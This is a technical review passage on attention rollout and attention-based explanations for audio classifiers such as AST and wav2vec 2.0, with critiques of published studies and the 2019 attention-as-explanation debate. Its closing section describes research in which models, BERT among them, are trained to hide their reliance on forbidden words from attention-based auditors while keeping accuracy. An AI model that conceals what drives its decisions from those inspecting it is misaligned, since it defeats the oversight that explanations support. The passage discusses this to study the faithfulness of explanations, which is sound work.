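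Averaging the rows assumes that all final vectors matter equally. They do contribute equally to the pooled vector, but the class score may still depend mostly on a few of them. For example, the linear layer could get strong evidence for the spoof class from the final vectors over the silence and almost none from the others. Averaging also tends to flatten the map. If every token received a total attention of 1, every column mean would be exactly 1/T, however selective the individual rows were.

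The alternative is to give each row a weight ω_t that reflects how much the decision depends on that final vector:

$$s_j=\frac{\sum_t \omega_t R_L(t,j)}{\sum_t \omega_t}$$

Suppose a recording has only three tokens, for a consonant, a vowel and a silence, with the rollout matrix

$$R_L=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.1&0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The plain average of the rows is (0.30, 0.37, 0.33), which puts the vowel slightly ahead. With the same attention matrices, weighting the last row by 0.8 and the other two by 0.1 each gives (0.16, 0.25, 0.59), which puts the silence far ahead.

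Weighting therefore assumes that the weights measure influence on the decision. When a classifier learns weights for pooling the frames, those are an obvious choice. Other classifiers pass the frames to a second network, which can combine or ignore them in ways that the transformer's attention matrices don't show. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) derives the row weights from gradients for one such classifier, Wav2Vec2-AASIST. Without information about the second network, a rollout map describes only the transformer's part of the classifier.

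### Why a time stamp looks more precise than it is

Columns of AST patches start 100 milliseconds apart, but each patch covers 175 milliseconds of the waveform. A patch spans 16 frames, and each frame uses a 25-millisecond window that starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one, which gives 15 × 10 + 25 = 175. A click at 1.02 seconds therefore falls into two columns, one starting at 0.9 seconds and the other at 1.0. A reader can't tell from the map whether the click or something else in those 175 milliseconds attracted the attention.

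The overlap can also create patterns in the picture. If a program adds each patch's score to every cell the patch covers, some cells receive one score and others two or four. The map would then show a regular grid of bright stripes even if every patch had the same score. Dividing each cell's total by the number of patches that cover it removes the stripes. Versions without overlap avoid the problem, and Gong and colleagues lost little accuracy with them. On the full AudioSet collection, mean average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the correct labels, was 0.451 without overlap and 0.459 with an overlap of 6.

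For wav2vec 2.0, the 25-millisecond receptive field looks much sharper, but the positional convolution has already mixed each token with its neighbours before the first attention layer. In our example, token 150 receives input from everything after about 1.7 seconds, including the final silence. Because rollout starts from the identity matrix, it attributes whatever the token received through this mixing to the moment at 3.0 seconds. How much this matters depends on the learned filters and can't be determined from the attention weights.

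Padding causes larger errors with short clips. A four-second recording fills only about 400 of AST's 1,024 frames, so 61 of the 101 columns, or 732 of the 1,212 patches, contain only padding. These patches still receive rollout scores, and would hold about 60% of the total if attention were spread evenly. If a plotting program squeezes the full map onto the four-second waveform, a vowel at 3.0 seconds appears at about 1.2. The analyst should instead cut the map at the end of the recording and report how much of the score was removed. This share can be informative because a detector's output can depend on the padded region, as Channing and colleagues found by occlusion. For clips longer than 10.24 seconds, the code discards the rest of the recording, so a blank stretch on the map means only that the model never received that sound.

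Finally, software often smooths the scores for display. *Listening with Attention* (2026), which uses rollout in a method for explaining speech recognisers such as Whisper, converts each frame number into a time using the model's step sizes and interpolates linearly between frames. Grinberg and colleagues likewise stretch their scores to the length of the waveform, which for our recording would turn 199 scores into 64,000. If two neighbouring tokens score 0.002 and 0.008, the curve passes through 0.005 halfway between them, although the model has no token there. Drawing one bar per token would show the real resolution.

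### Listening to a map

A highlighted region on a spectrogram means little to someone who can't read spectrograms, and the flaws in synthetic speech are often easier to hear than to see. The simplest solution is to play the recording with its volume following the time curve. *ATTHEAR* (Akman and Schuller, 2024) combines the attention weights with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which splits a sound into recurring spectral patterns.

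NMF approximates a spectrogram X as the product of two smaller matrices, X ≈ WH, in which no entry is negative. Each column of W is a spectral pattern, such as the spectrum of a hum or a hiss, and the matching row of H records how strongly that pattern is active at each moment. Because nothing can be negative, the patterns can only add up and never cancel each other, so they often resemble separate components of the sound. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, in *Listen to Interpret*, another method for making audio networks' decisions audible, learn the patterns from training recordings by minimising

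$$D(X\,|\,WH)+\mu\lVert H\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the product fits the spectrogram. The second penalises activity, so that only a few patterns are active at a time. Each pattern has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise making H smaller and W larger would avoid the penalty.

Ordinary non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) fits the matrix H, which shows when each pattern is active, to the recording. AttHear instead calculates H from attention weights, then builds a sound from the portions it ranks as most relevant. Akman and Schuller applied it to spoken keywords and environmental sounds.

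Suppose a recording has a steady hum with an activity of 4 at three successive moments, and a hiss with an activity of 5 at the second moment only. The attention scores for the three moments are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If we divide the scores by their maximum and multiply both activities by the result, the hum becomes 0.5, 4 and 0.5, and the hiss remains 0, 5 and 0. The listener hears a burst of hum and hiss together, even if the classifier used only the hiss, because the time scores apply to both patterns. Separate scores for each pattern could avoid this, but they would need information about frequency, which wav2vec 2.0's attention weights don't contain.

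Silence is even harder to present this way. Suppose a detector relies on the final silence of the four-second recording, and a rollout map correctly gives that silence four times the score of the vowel. If the vowel's amplitude is 100 times that of the background noise in the silence, scaling the volume by the scores still leaves the vowel 25 times stronger. The listener would hear a buzzing vowel and probably conclude that the detector had noticed the buzz. For detectors that rely on silence, an analyst should show the time curve alongside the sound.

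Very short excerpts are also hard to recognise by ear. At a voice pitch of 100 hertz, a 25-millisecond excerpt contains only two and a half vibrations of the vocal folds and sounds like little more than a click. To make it recognisable, the analyst has to include some of the surrounding speech, and the listener may then react to sounds that the map did not highlight. Rebuilding audio from a spectrogram can also make it sound metallic, particularly when the software has to estimate the phase of the waves, which a mel spectrogram does not store. In work on synthetic speech, a listener could easily mistake this for the flaw the detector is supposed to have found. Comparing the rebuilt passage with the original recording by ear helps catch such mistakes.

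*Visual and Aural Explanations for Transformer-Based Deepfake Detection* adapts rollout and occlusion to produce both pictures and sounds, and argues that listening to what models attend to can begin to reveal how real and fake voices differ. Listening may well suggest features worth investigating, but an artefact heard in a high-scoring passage may also occur in low-scoring ones. Playing listeners both kinds of passage without telling them which is which would show whether the map singles out the artefact, but not whether the detector's output depends on it.

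Grinberg and colleagues make the more technical objection that AttHear does not assign importance scores to the time steps of the input. An analyst who has only the sound AttHear produces can't remove moments of the recording in order of importance to see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

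## What studies of audio classifiers have found with rollout

Most published uses of rollout on audio models show maps for only a few recordings. Lau, Huntly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Pretrained Speech Models for Automatic Speech Assessment of Voice Disorders*, applied rollout to an AST classifier that separates healthy from disordered voices. A few months later, Channing and colleagues plotted rollout for a detector of synthetic speech. Makineni, Geng and Tian (2025), in *Full-Frequency Temporal Patching and Structured Masking for Enhanced Audio Classification*, used rollout to compare two ways of cutting a spectrogram into patches. Heritage, Resti and colleagues (2026), in *XSQ-AST*, compared rollout with other methods on a model that rates the quality of synthetic speech. *Listening with Attention* covers speech recognisers, which transcribe recordings instead of classifying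 them, but it measures what happens when highlighted sound is removed.

| Study | Model and task | Method | Recordings | Test on the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | AST, voice disorders | Gradient-weighted variant | Hand-picked, two in the main text and more in an appendix | None |
| Channing and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0, synthetic speech | Product of attention matrices | 2 | None for rollout |
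| Makineni and colleagues | AST, sound events | Rollout | 1 | None |
| Heritage and colleagues | AST-based model, speech quality | Rollout and four alternatives | 30 | None, but a comparison with 40 listeners |
| *Listening with Attention* | Whisper and Canary-Qwen, speech recognition | Rollout combined with other weightings | Standard speech collections | Deletion and insertion |

### Detectors of synthetic speech

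Channing and colleagues fine-tuned AST and wav2vec 2.0 on ASVspoof 5, a 2024 collection with 18 kinds of synthetic speech. Both detectors were more than 99% accurate on six-second clips from the same collection. The researchers then computed rollout for one bona fide clip and one spoof, and plotted the CLS token's scores over wav2vec 2.0's 20-millisecond tokens. They observed that influential tokens typically appear in groups.

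We should expect groups in almost any recording. A vowel of 100 milliseconds spans five tokens, and neighbouring tokens resemble each other because the positional convolution has mixed them. If two tokens have nearly the same key vector, every query gives them nearly the same weight. The groups are convenient for an analyst, because 200 milliseconds of sound is more useful to play back than 20. But they would appear whether or not the detector's decision depended on those sounds, and Channing and colleagues did not test for that dependence by silencing a group and running the detector again.

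There is also some doubt about what the curves show. The paper prints the rollout formula as W⁽¹⁾W⁽²⁾…W⁽ᴸ⁾, which leaves out the identity matrix and puts layer 1 on the left. That order is wrong when queries are in the rows, as they are in the paper's own attention formula. In the earlier example with a vowel and a silence, this product gives CLS the scores 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which are the weights of layer 2 alone. This happens because all rows of layer 2 are the same in that example, and multiplying by such a matrix on the right returns its row, whatever happened in the layers below. The detector's last layers may come close to this case, since Channing and colleagues found that attention was local in the early layers and widely distributed in the later ones. If they used the printed formula, the curves may contain little beyond the last layer's attention. The code may differ from the formula,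 so anyone building on the result would need to check the code first.

In the same paper, the researchers tested AST by occlusion. For clips of every length they tried, masking the start of the padding changed the prediction most. They call this result unhelpful for explaining the decision. Citing work on image transformers, they suggest that the network stores information about the whole clip at fixed locations.

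Other explanations are possible. The mask measured 200 by 50 cells and moved in steps of 100 by 25. Because the spectrogram has only 128 frequency bands, the 200 must count frames, so each mask covered two seconds. A mask starting five seconds into a six-second clip hides the last second of speech and the first second of padding. The detector may therefore be responding to how the recording ends, which would fit what Müller and colleagues found about silence in an earlier ASVspoof collection. The mask's fill value also matters, because if it differs from the padding value, the mask adds a visible block to a previously uniform region. Repeating the test with narrower masks and several fill values would help separate these explanations.

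The padding result can't confirm or refute the rollout curves, because the occlusion maps come from AST and the rollout curves from wav2vec 2.0. A rollout map of the AST detector on the same clips would have allowed a direct comparison. If that map gave the start of the padding a low score, the two methods would give conflicting results for the region where masking had the largest effect.

Channing and colleagues require an explanation to be specific to the recording, the time and the unnatural feature. They state that occlusion meets all three requirements, but do not say the same of rollout. Rollout meets the time requirement, within the limits on resolution described earlier.

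It is harder to tell whether the curves are specific to the recording. Attention weights depend on the input, so two clips will practically always get different maps, but much of each map could still be common to all recordings. An analyst could check this by averaging the maps of many clips, not just two, and looking at what remains after subtracting the average. A wav2vec 2.0 map can't identify the feature. An AST map does cover frequency, but a high score for a low-frequency patch would only show the analyst where to look, and wouldn't distinguish an odd resonance from a hum.

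*Interpreting A Pre-trained Model Is A Key For Model Architecture Optimization* (2021) had already plotted the attention of all 12 layers of wav2vec 2.0 for six recordings of read speech, although Channing and colleagues write that researchers had not yet visualised attention for audio. Its heat maps show a clear diagonal in the first layer, where frames attend to their neighbours, and a few "popular" frames that receive attention from distant frames. The study took these popular frames as a possible sign of overfitting. Researchers now often treat such positions as attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention although they carry little relevant content. *AURA* (2026), which describes a model that answers questions about sound, leaves the first audio position out of its attention maps for this reason.

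More broadly, Channing and colleagues wanted to find out how well detectors handle unfamiliar recordings. They tested the models trained on ASVspoof 5 on 3,000 clips from FakeAVCeleb, an older dataset, half of them real and half fake. AST classified 85% of the clips correctly and wav2vec 2.0 classified 81% correctly. A set of decision trees using 37 hand-designed sound features got 51% right, about as good as guessing.

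The two transformers failed in different ways. AST's precision and recall were both about 0.85. Wav2vec 2.0 had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.63, so it missed 37% of the clips in one class but misclassified only about 2% of the other. An explanation method could help, for example by showing whether the missed clips share a pattern that the correctly classified ones lack. Channing and colleagues published no rollout maps for these clips, and they acknowledge that their methods don't fully explain why a model fails on a particular recording.

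*Visual and Aural Explanations for Transformer-Based Deepfake Detection*, a workshop paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, used the same transfer from ASVspoof 5 to FakeAVCeleb. It found that the most accurate models "often attend to unintuitive or non-semantic features". This is plausible, given how much detectors can learn from silence. However, a rollout map that highlights background noise would look the same whether the noise was acting as an attention sink or the detector had learned to use it. The finding is therefore better evidence of where these models attend than of which sounds make them accurate. It would be more convincing if altering the non-semantic parts also changed the predictions.

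### Comparing two models by their maps

Lau and colleagues used the Saarbrücken Voice Database, which has recordings of 1,002 people with voice disorders and 851 without. Every speaker in the study says "Guten Morgen, wie geht es Ihnen?" (good morning, how are you?). The researchers built two classifiers from an AST model trained on general sounds, one by training only a linear layer on top of the frozen transformer and the other by training the whole network. Full training raised the average recall over the two classes from 0.72 to 0.82.

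Lau and colleagues call their method attention rollout, but their formula multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for the chosen class and drops negative values. This is the gradient-weighted relevance method of Chefer and colleagues. Lau and colleagues cut the padding from the maps, laid them over the spectrograms and marked the phonemes with alignment software. They picked recordings to cover four cases: both models right, both wrong, and each one right where the other was wrong.

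In these examples, both models tended to give high scores to the vowel /ɔ/ and to the sequence /e/, /s/, /i/, /n/. The highest scores did not always fall on the loudest parts of the spectrogram. After full training, the maps were more concentrated and their peaks often moved, but the researchers found no consistent pattern in the shifts. They conclude that specific phonemes may matter for assessing voices by computer.

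The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Both classifiers favoured the same phonemes, although the frozen transformer had never been trained on voice disorders, so the preference may come from the original training on general sounds. The gradients pass through the trained linear layer, which gives the frozen model's maps some connection to the task. Ordinary rollout maps would have none, because training the linear layer does not change the attention weights. For any given recording, rollout would produce the same map for a siren detector built on the same frozen transformer as for the voice disorder detector.

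Every speaker says the same sentence, so /ɔ/ always comes early in the recording, in "Morgen". The models might be responding to its position in the clip, or to the stressed syllable, rather than to the vowel itself. A second sentence with the phonemes in different places would help separate these explanations. The high-scoring sequence also includes /s/, which speakers produce without vibrating their vocal folds, so it isn't obvious why it should reveal a voice disorder. Lau and colleagues treat the maps mainly as a source of hypotheses. They plan to design speech tasks around the highlighted phonemes and test them on other collections.

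Makineni and colleagues also compared two models, but drew a firmer conclusion from fewer maps. They replaced AST's square patches with tall ones that cover all frequencies, and also changed how the training data was masked. When both models were trained from scratch on a subset of AudioSet with about 18,700 clips, mean average precision was 11.25 for the square-patch model and 18.32 for the new one. To explain the gain, they show rollout maps for one clip, labelled "Keys Jangling" and "Car". They say the new model focuses on high-energy parts of the spectrogram and ignores background noise, while the square-patch model spreads its attention over regions without critical information.

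Part of this contrast follows from the shape of the patches. A tall patch has one score for all frequencies, so a map made of them consists of vertical bands. Jangling keys also form vertical bands on a spectrogram, because each clink is short and covers many frequencies. The map would therefore somewhat resemble the sound even if the model had learned nothing about keys. A smoothly changing sound, such as an engine's hum, would have been a harder case.

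Researchers also disagree about what a good map looks like. Makineni and colleagues treat attention to loud regions as a sign that their model has found the relevant events. Lau and colleagues found high scores away from the loudest regions and hoped these might indicate clinically useful features. Without testing the model's behaviour, researchers can interpret either pattern favourably.

### Agreement with listeners

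Heritage and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They studied SQ-AST, a model based on AST that rates a recording from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for four properties: noisiness, discontinuity, colouration (an unnatural timbre) and loudness. They wanted to find the moments in a recording that lower these ratings. They computed raw attention, rollout and attention flow as Abnar and Zuidema describe them, and added a version of Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition that uses the gradients of the output to weight a layer's activations. They kept the positive and negative parts of the Grad-CAM map separate, giving five maps in all.

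Forty listeners then marked the troublesome passages in 30 recordings of synthetic speech. The researchers smoothed the listeners' marks and the models' scores into curves over time and compared them by rank correlation. The median correlation was 0.444 for rollout, 0.403 for positive Grad-CAM, 0.378 for flow, 0.034 for negative Grad-CAM and −0.020 for raw attention.

Rollout and flow both performed significantly better than raw attention in a paired test (p < 0.001), which suggests that combining the layers recovers timing information that raw attention loses. The differences among the three best methods are small. The correlation exceeded 0.3 in 20 of the 30 recordings for rollout, 19 for Grad-CAM and 18 for flow. In 21 of the recordings, the moment rollout scored highest was in the half of the bins that listeners had highlighted most, compared with 22 for flow and 18 for Grad-CAM.

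A second analysis compared the maps with each listener separately. It used the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen moment the listener marked has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC was 0.666 for rollout, 0.662 for Grad-CAM, 0.626 for flow and 0.496 for raw attention. At the median, rollout therefore scores the unmarked moment higher about a third of the time.

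Heritage and colleagues conclude that different methods suit different kinds of artefact. Their own two measures mostly disagree about which method that is:

| Quality rating | Highest median correlation | Highest median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Grad-CAM, 0.649 | Rollout, 0.691 |
| Noisiness | Flow, 0.389 | Grad-CAM, 0.665 |
| Discontinuity | Rollout, 0.358 | Grad-CAM, 0.628 |
| Colouration | Flow, 0.732 | Rollout, 0.741 |
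| Loudness | Grad-CAM, 0.625 | Grad-CAM, 0.861 |

The two measures favour the same method only for loudness. The 30 recordings are divided among five ratings, so each row is based on about six recordings, and these rankings could easily change with a new sample. Rollout doesn't depend on the target output, so if SQ-AST computes all its ratings from one transformer, a recording has the same rollout map for every rating. The differences between rows in rollout's results would then come from the recordings, not from any sensitivity to a type of artefact.

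The choice of recordings may have helped all the methods. The researchers hand-picked recordings with localised artefacts, which are associated with low flatness scores, a measure of how evenly a map spreads over time. This made the test less likely to include recordings with nearly flat maps, for which the methods would have been of little use.

Agreement with listeners is evidence of plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg reject human labels as a test of faithfulness. Such agreement is slightly better evidence of faithfulness here than for a detector of synthetic speech, because SQ-AST is meant to predict how people judge a recording. Its overall ratings tended to be lower when listeners felt the artefacts affected the recording more strongly (correlation −0.638). A model that rates speech the way listeners do may well use the same moments, but it could also reach the right rating from the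 general timbre of the voice. In that case, a map that matched the listeners' marks would be unfaithful. Rollout scores also have no sign, so they can't distinguish a click that lowered the rating from a clean passage that raised it. Replacing the highlighted passages with clean speech and checking whether the rating rises would test both whether the model used those passages and whether they lowered the rating.

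### Results from changing the input or the model

*Listening with Attention* comes closer to such a test. Its method traces each transcribed word back to the audio frames that supported it. It gives more weight to attention heads with focused patterns, combines the layers by a form of rollout, multiplies the weights by gradients and adjusts for how much each layer matters. The study tested rollout's contribution by replacing it with attention from a single layer while keeping the other steps.

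On the speech recogniser Whisper, the deletion score rose from 0.45 to 0.54 without rollout. A lower score means that removing the top-ranked frames worsens recognition sooner. The highlighted frames also matched the true position of the word less well, with that measure falling from 0.72 to 0.63. The study estimates that the deletion score varies by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs, so the difference is probably real but not large. Leaving out the weighting of heads had a larger effect, giving a deletion score of 0.57. These results show that rollout can improve a method that also uses gradients, but not how rollout would perform alone, because the study did not test plain rollout.

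Models that use attention to discard part of their input provide another kind of evidence. *Attention-based Adaptive Structured Patchout Spectrogram Transformer for Music Classification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) modifies a music classifier that normally drops patches at random to shorten its input. The modified version keeps the frequency rows and time columns to which the CLS token attends most, using the attention of single layers instead of rollout. Genre recognition accuracy rose from 84.84% to 86.11%. Judging by the published percentages, each genre had about 30 test recordings, so the gain is about four recordings in total. For instrument recognition, mean average precision rose from 84.30% to 84.95%.

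The gain may suggest that attention is related to useful content, but the two versions also differ in when they drop the patches. The original drops them before the first layer. The new one drops them after the attention layers have begun to mix information between patches, so part of a dropped patch's content may already have reached other patches. A fair control would drop random patches at the same stage.

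Fullwood and Monrose (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, used occlusion instead of attention to find the cues that a detector of synthetic speech uses. They chose AST because its spectrogram input lets an analyst locate a cue in both time and frequency. By comparing the occlusion heat maps of detectors trained in different ways, they found undesirable behaviour on audio that had passed through codecs, the compression programs used for internet calls. They designed a new form of training data to correct it, and the retrained detector recovered 51.6% of the performance it had lost on such audio. The retraining tested a prediction about the detector that they had drawn from the maps. Studies of rollout maps on audio classifiers have not yet done this.

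## Whether attention weights explain a decision

A study that shows attention maps without testing them assumes that attention weights explain the decision, whether or not it uses rollout. *Pitch Imperfect* (Warren, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of synthetic speech that receives six measurements of the voice instead of the audio: the mean and standard deviation of both the pitch and the harmonic-to-noise ratio, jitter (how much the length of successive vocal-fold cycles varies) and shimmer (how much their amplitude varies). A recurrent network, which processes the recording one short window after another, classifies it from these measurements. The detector's equal error rate on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake collection was 24.7%, within the range of the four baseline systems.

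To explain the detector's decisions, Warren and colleagues retrained the network with a self-attention layer after the input and found the window with the highest attention weight in each recording. In these windows, genuine speech had, on average, less jitter, less shimmer and a higher mean pitch than fake speech. They concluded that jitter, shimmer and mean pitch influence the decision most.

The attention weights can't show that the classifier relies on jitter. All six measurements in a window share one weight, so the weights can rank moments but not features. The recordings differ in jitter, but they may differ just as much in windows with low weights. A direct test would be to replace every jitter value with the average and measure the loss of accuracy.

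Even the weaker claim, that the detector decided on the strength of the highlighted moments, takes three steps:

1. The model mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their attention weights.
2. A token with more weight therefore has more influence on the output.
3. The tokens with the highest weights are therefore the reasons for the decision.

Rollout depends on the first step in every layer. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, describes proportional mixing as the assumption behind rollout.

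The debate about this inference began in 2019 with text classifiers much simpler than AST. In a typical one, a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions) turns each word into a vector h_t, called a hidden state. A single attention layer averages these vectors with weights α_t, and an output layer with learned weights θ computes the score:

$$s=\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t=\sum_t \alpha_t e_t,\qquad e_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

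The number e_t is the evidence that the output layer finds in hidden state t. Suppose a speech detector works this way, and a positive score means spoof:

| Token | Attention weight | Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Vowel | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Silence | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

The score is 0.5, so the detector labels the recording a spoof. The first step of the inference holds exactly for the hidden states, because the layer mixes them in proportion to their weights. The other two steps fail. The vowel influences the score more than the consonant despite its lower weight, and the consonant, which has the highest weight, is evidence against the verdict. An attention weight can't be negative, so it can't show that a feature counts against the verdict. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) proposed a test of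 whether an explanation correctly identifies a feature as raising or lowering the output.

### Do higher weights mean more influence?

An example only shows that the inference can fail. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, measured how well it holds in trained models. They used LSTM classifiers on film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, and also tested models that answer questions and compare sentences. For each text, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient and leave-one-out, a form of occlusion that deletes one word at a time.

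They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the IMDB film reviews, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means they agreed on about two thirds of the pairs, compared with half for unrelated rankings. Between attention and leave-one-out, τ was about 0.30. Agreement was lowest on the task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, where τ was 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much more than either did with attention.

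Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the truth about a model, and they acknowledge that many irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings. But when they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on the film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65, which noise alone would not explain. They suspect that the LSTM causes the low correlation, because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text. A heat map displays the weight on a hidden state as if it were a weight on the word at that position.

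In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever those states contain. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes. The researchers set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

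Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But in models that attend to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document, in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another, from the highest weight down, until the class changed. They compared this with ordering the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of the weight and its gradient.

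The three-token example shows why the order of removal matters. Ranking tokens by weight removes the consonant first, which leaves only evidence for a spoof, and the verdict doesn't change even after the vowel is removed too. Ranking them by weight times gradient, the contribution in the last column, removes the vowel first. The remaining weights become 0.875 for the consonant and 0.125 for the silence, the score falls to about −0.38, and the verdict flips after one removal.

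The trained models behaved similarly. Serrano and Smith tested 16 models whose encoders mix context into each word or sentence. In ten of them, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. This comparison is stronger evidence against attention than the number of removals, which was often very high, because even a perfect ranking can need many removals. If every vowel in a recording has the same buzz, for example, most of the vowels have to be removed before the decision changes.

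When the encoder could mix each word only with its close neighbours, the class changed after far fewer removals. With no mixing, attention generally ranked items at least as well as gradients did. Together, the two studies suggest that attention weights are a reasonable guide to influence when each vector still represents its own word, but a poor one when an encoder has spread information across the vectors.

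### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested whether a prediction depends on its particular attention weights. They kept the hidden states of a trained model fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. In many cases, the prediction barely changed even though the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and found very different alternatives for many texts in every dataset. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with essentially the same output.

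The one exception was identifying diabetes from a hospital summary, where changing the attention weights usually did change the model's output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words very strongly indicate the diagnosis. By analogy, attention may be more informative about a recording with one audible splice than about one with a faint artefact in every syllable.

This experiment addresses the third step of the inference, from influential tokens to reasons. If highlighting "was" would explain the prediction equally well, presenting "waste" as the reason is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) raised two objections in *Attention is not not Explanation*. First, the alternative weights came from a search, not from a trained model. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so a fair test has to retrain the whole model. Second, attention offers "*an* explanation;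 not *the* explanation", and finding another explanation does not make it false.

The three-token example supports the second objection. Exchanging the weights of the vowel and the silence leaves the score at 0.5, since both carry the same evidence, but the vowel still contributed 0.8 in the original calculation and only 0.4 in the new one. However, the objection doesn't help with the consonant, whose high weight misrepresents its role whether or not other weights would give the same score.

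Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results and proposed four tests. In the first, they fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the models. On the posts about baseball and hockey, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention weights can hardly explain a model's decisions if it performs almost as well with equal weights, so they dropped this dataset and another news collection. The small effect of attention may account for the very low correlations on the baseball and hockey posts, but not for all the weak ones. On the diabetes dataset, where equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, the correlation with gradients was still only 0.38 to 0.47.

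In a second test, eight models were trained from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary for that reason alone. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between models, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less surprising.

The third test retrained the whole model to keep its predictions while changing its attention. The training objective was

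$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where b is the original model and a the new one. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. On IMDB, the new model's F1 was 0.906 and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. The attention weights differed by 0.405 on a scale where two sets with no overlap score about 0.69. So misleading alternatives exist even under the stricter rules, although they were less extreme than those from the search.

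Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the weights to a simple network that processes each word without context. They compared equal weights, weights the simple network learned for itself, weights from the original LSTM, and weights from the model trained to have different attention. The resulting F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
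|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, and the alternative weights did much worse on three. Ordinary training therefore seems to give high weights to words that carry information about the class. This makes it more plausible that highly weighted words influenced the decision, but doesn't establish it, because a word can be useful to a second network without having affected the first network's decision on a particular text.

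Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. They disagree with Jain and Wallace less than the two titles suggest. The two papers agree most closely about faithful explanations, which are the kind a forensic analyst needs.

### Models trained to hide what they use

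Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also altered attention through training, but with an auditor in mind. They chose words that a model was not supposed to use, such as "he" and "she" when predicting whether a biography belongs to a physician or a surgeon. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log\left(1-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\alpha_i\right)$$

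Here 𝓘 is the set of forbidden words. The penalty is near zero when these words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 1.

One of the models was BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and a CLS token, which makes this the most relevant of the early experiments for AST. To measure how much each task depended on the forbidden words, Pruthi and colleagues also trained models on texts without them. These are BERT's results, with attention averaged over its heads:

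| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention to the words | With penalty: accuracy, attention to the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment of a review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |
| Outcome of a reference letter | 68.2% | 74.7%, 2.6% | 76.2%, under 0.1% |

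In the sentiment task, each text was a review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden. BERT's attention to the review fell to nearly zero, yet it still classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly, which it could only do by using them.

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways models do this. In an LSTM, the information moves to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the attention to gendered pronouns to exactly zero, the LSTM still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases. Models that can't move information in advance tend to lengthen the vectors of the forbidden words. A vector of length 1,000 with a weight of 0.001 adds as much to the mixture as a vector of length 1 with a weight of 1. The first step of the inference then fails, because the amount of information mixed in no longer follows the weights.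 *Order in the Court* (2021) lists taking vector length into account as one of the repairs offered in response to the 2019 criticism.

Rollout might also be misleading. In the BERT experiment, a mask kept the forbidden and permitted words from attending to each other, so CLS could get information about the forbidden words only by attending to them directly. If the penalty keeps that attention low in every layer, these words will also score near zero in the CLS row of the rollout matrix. If it does so only in some layers, attention in the others could still raise their scores. Pruthi and colleagues did not compute rollout, so this is untested.

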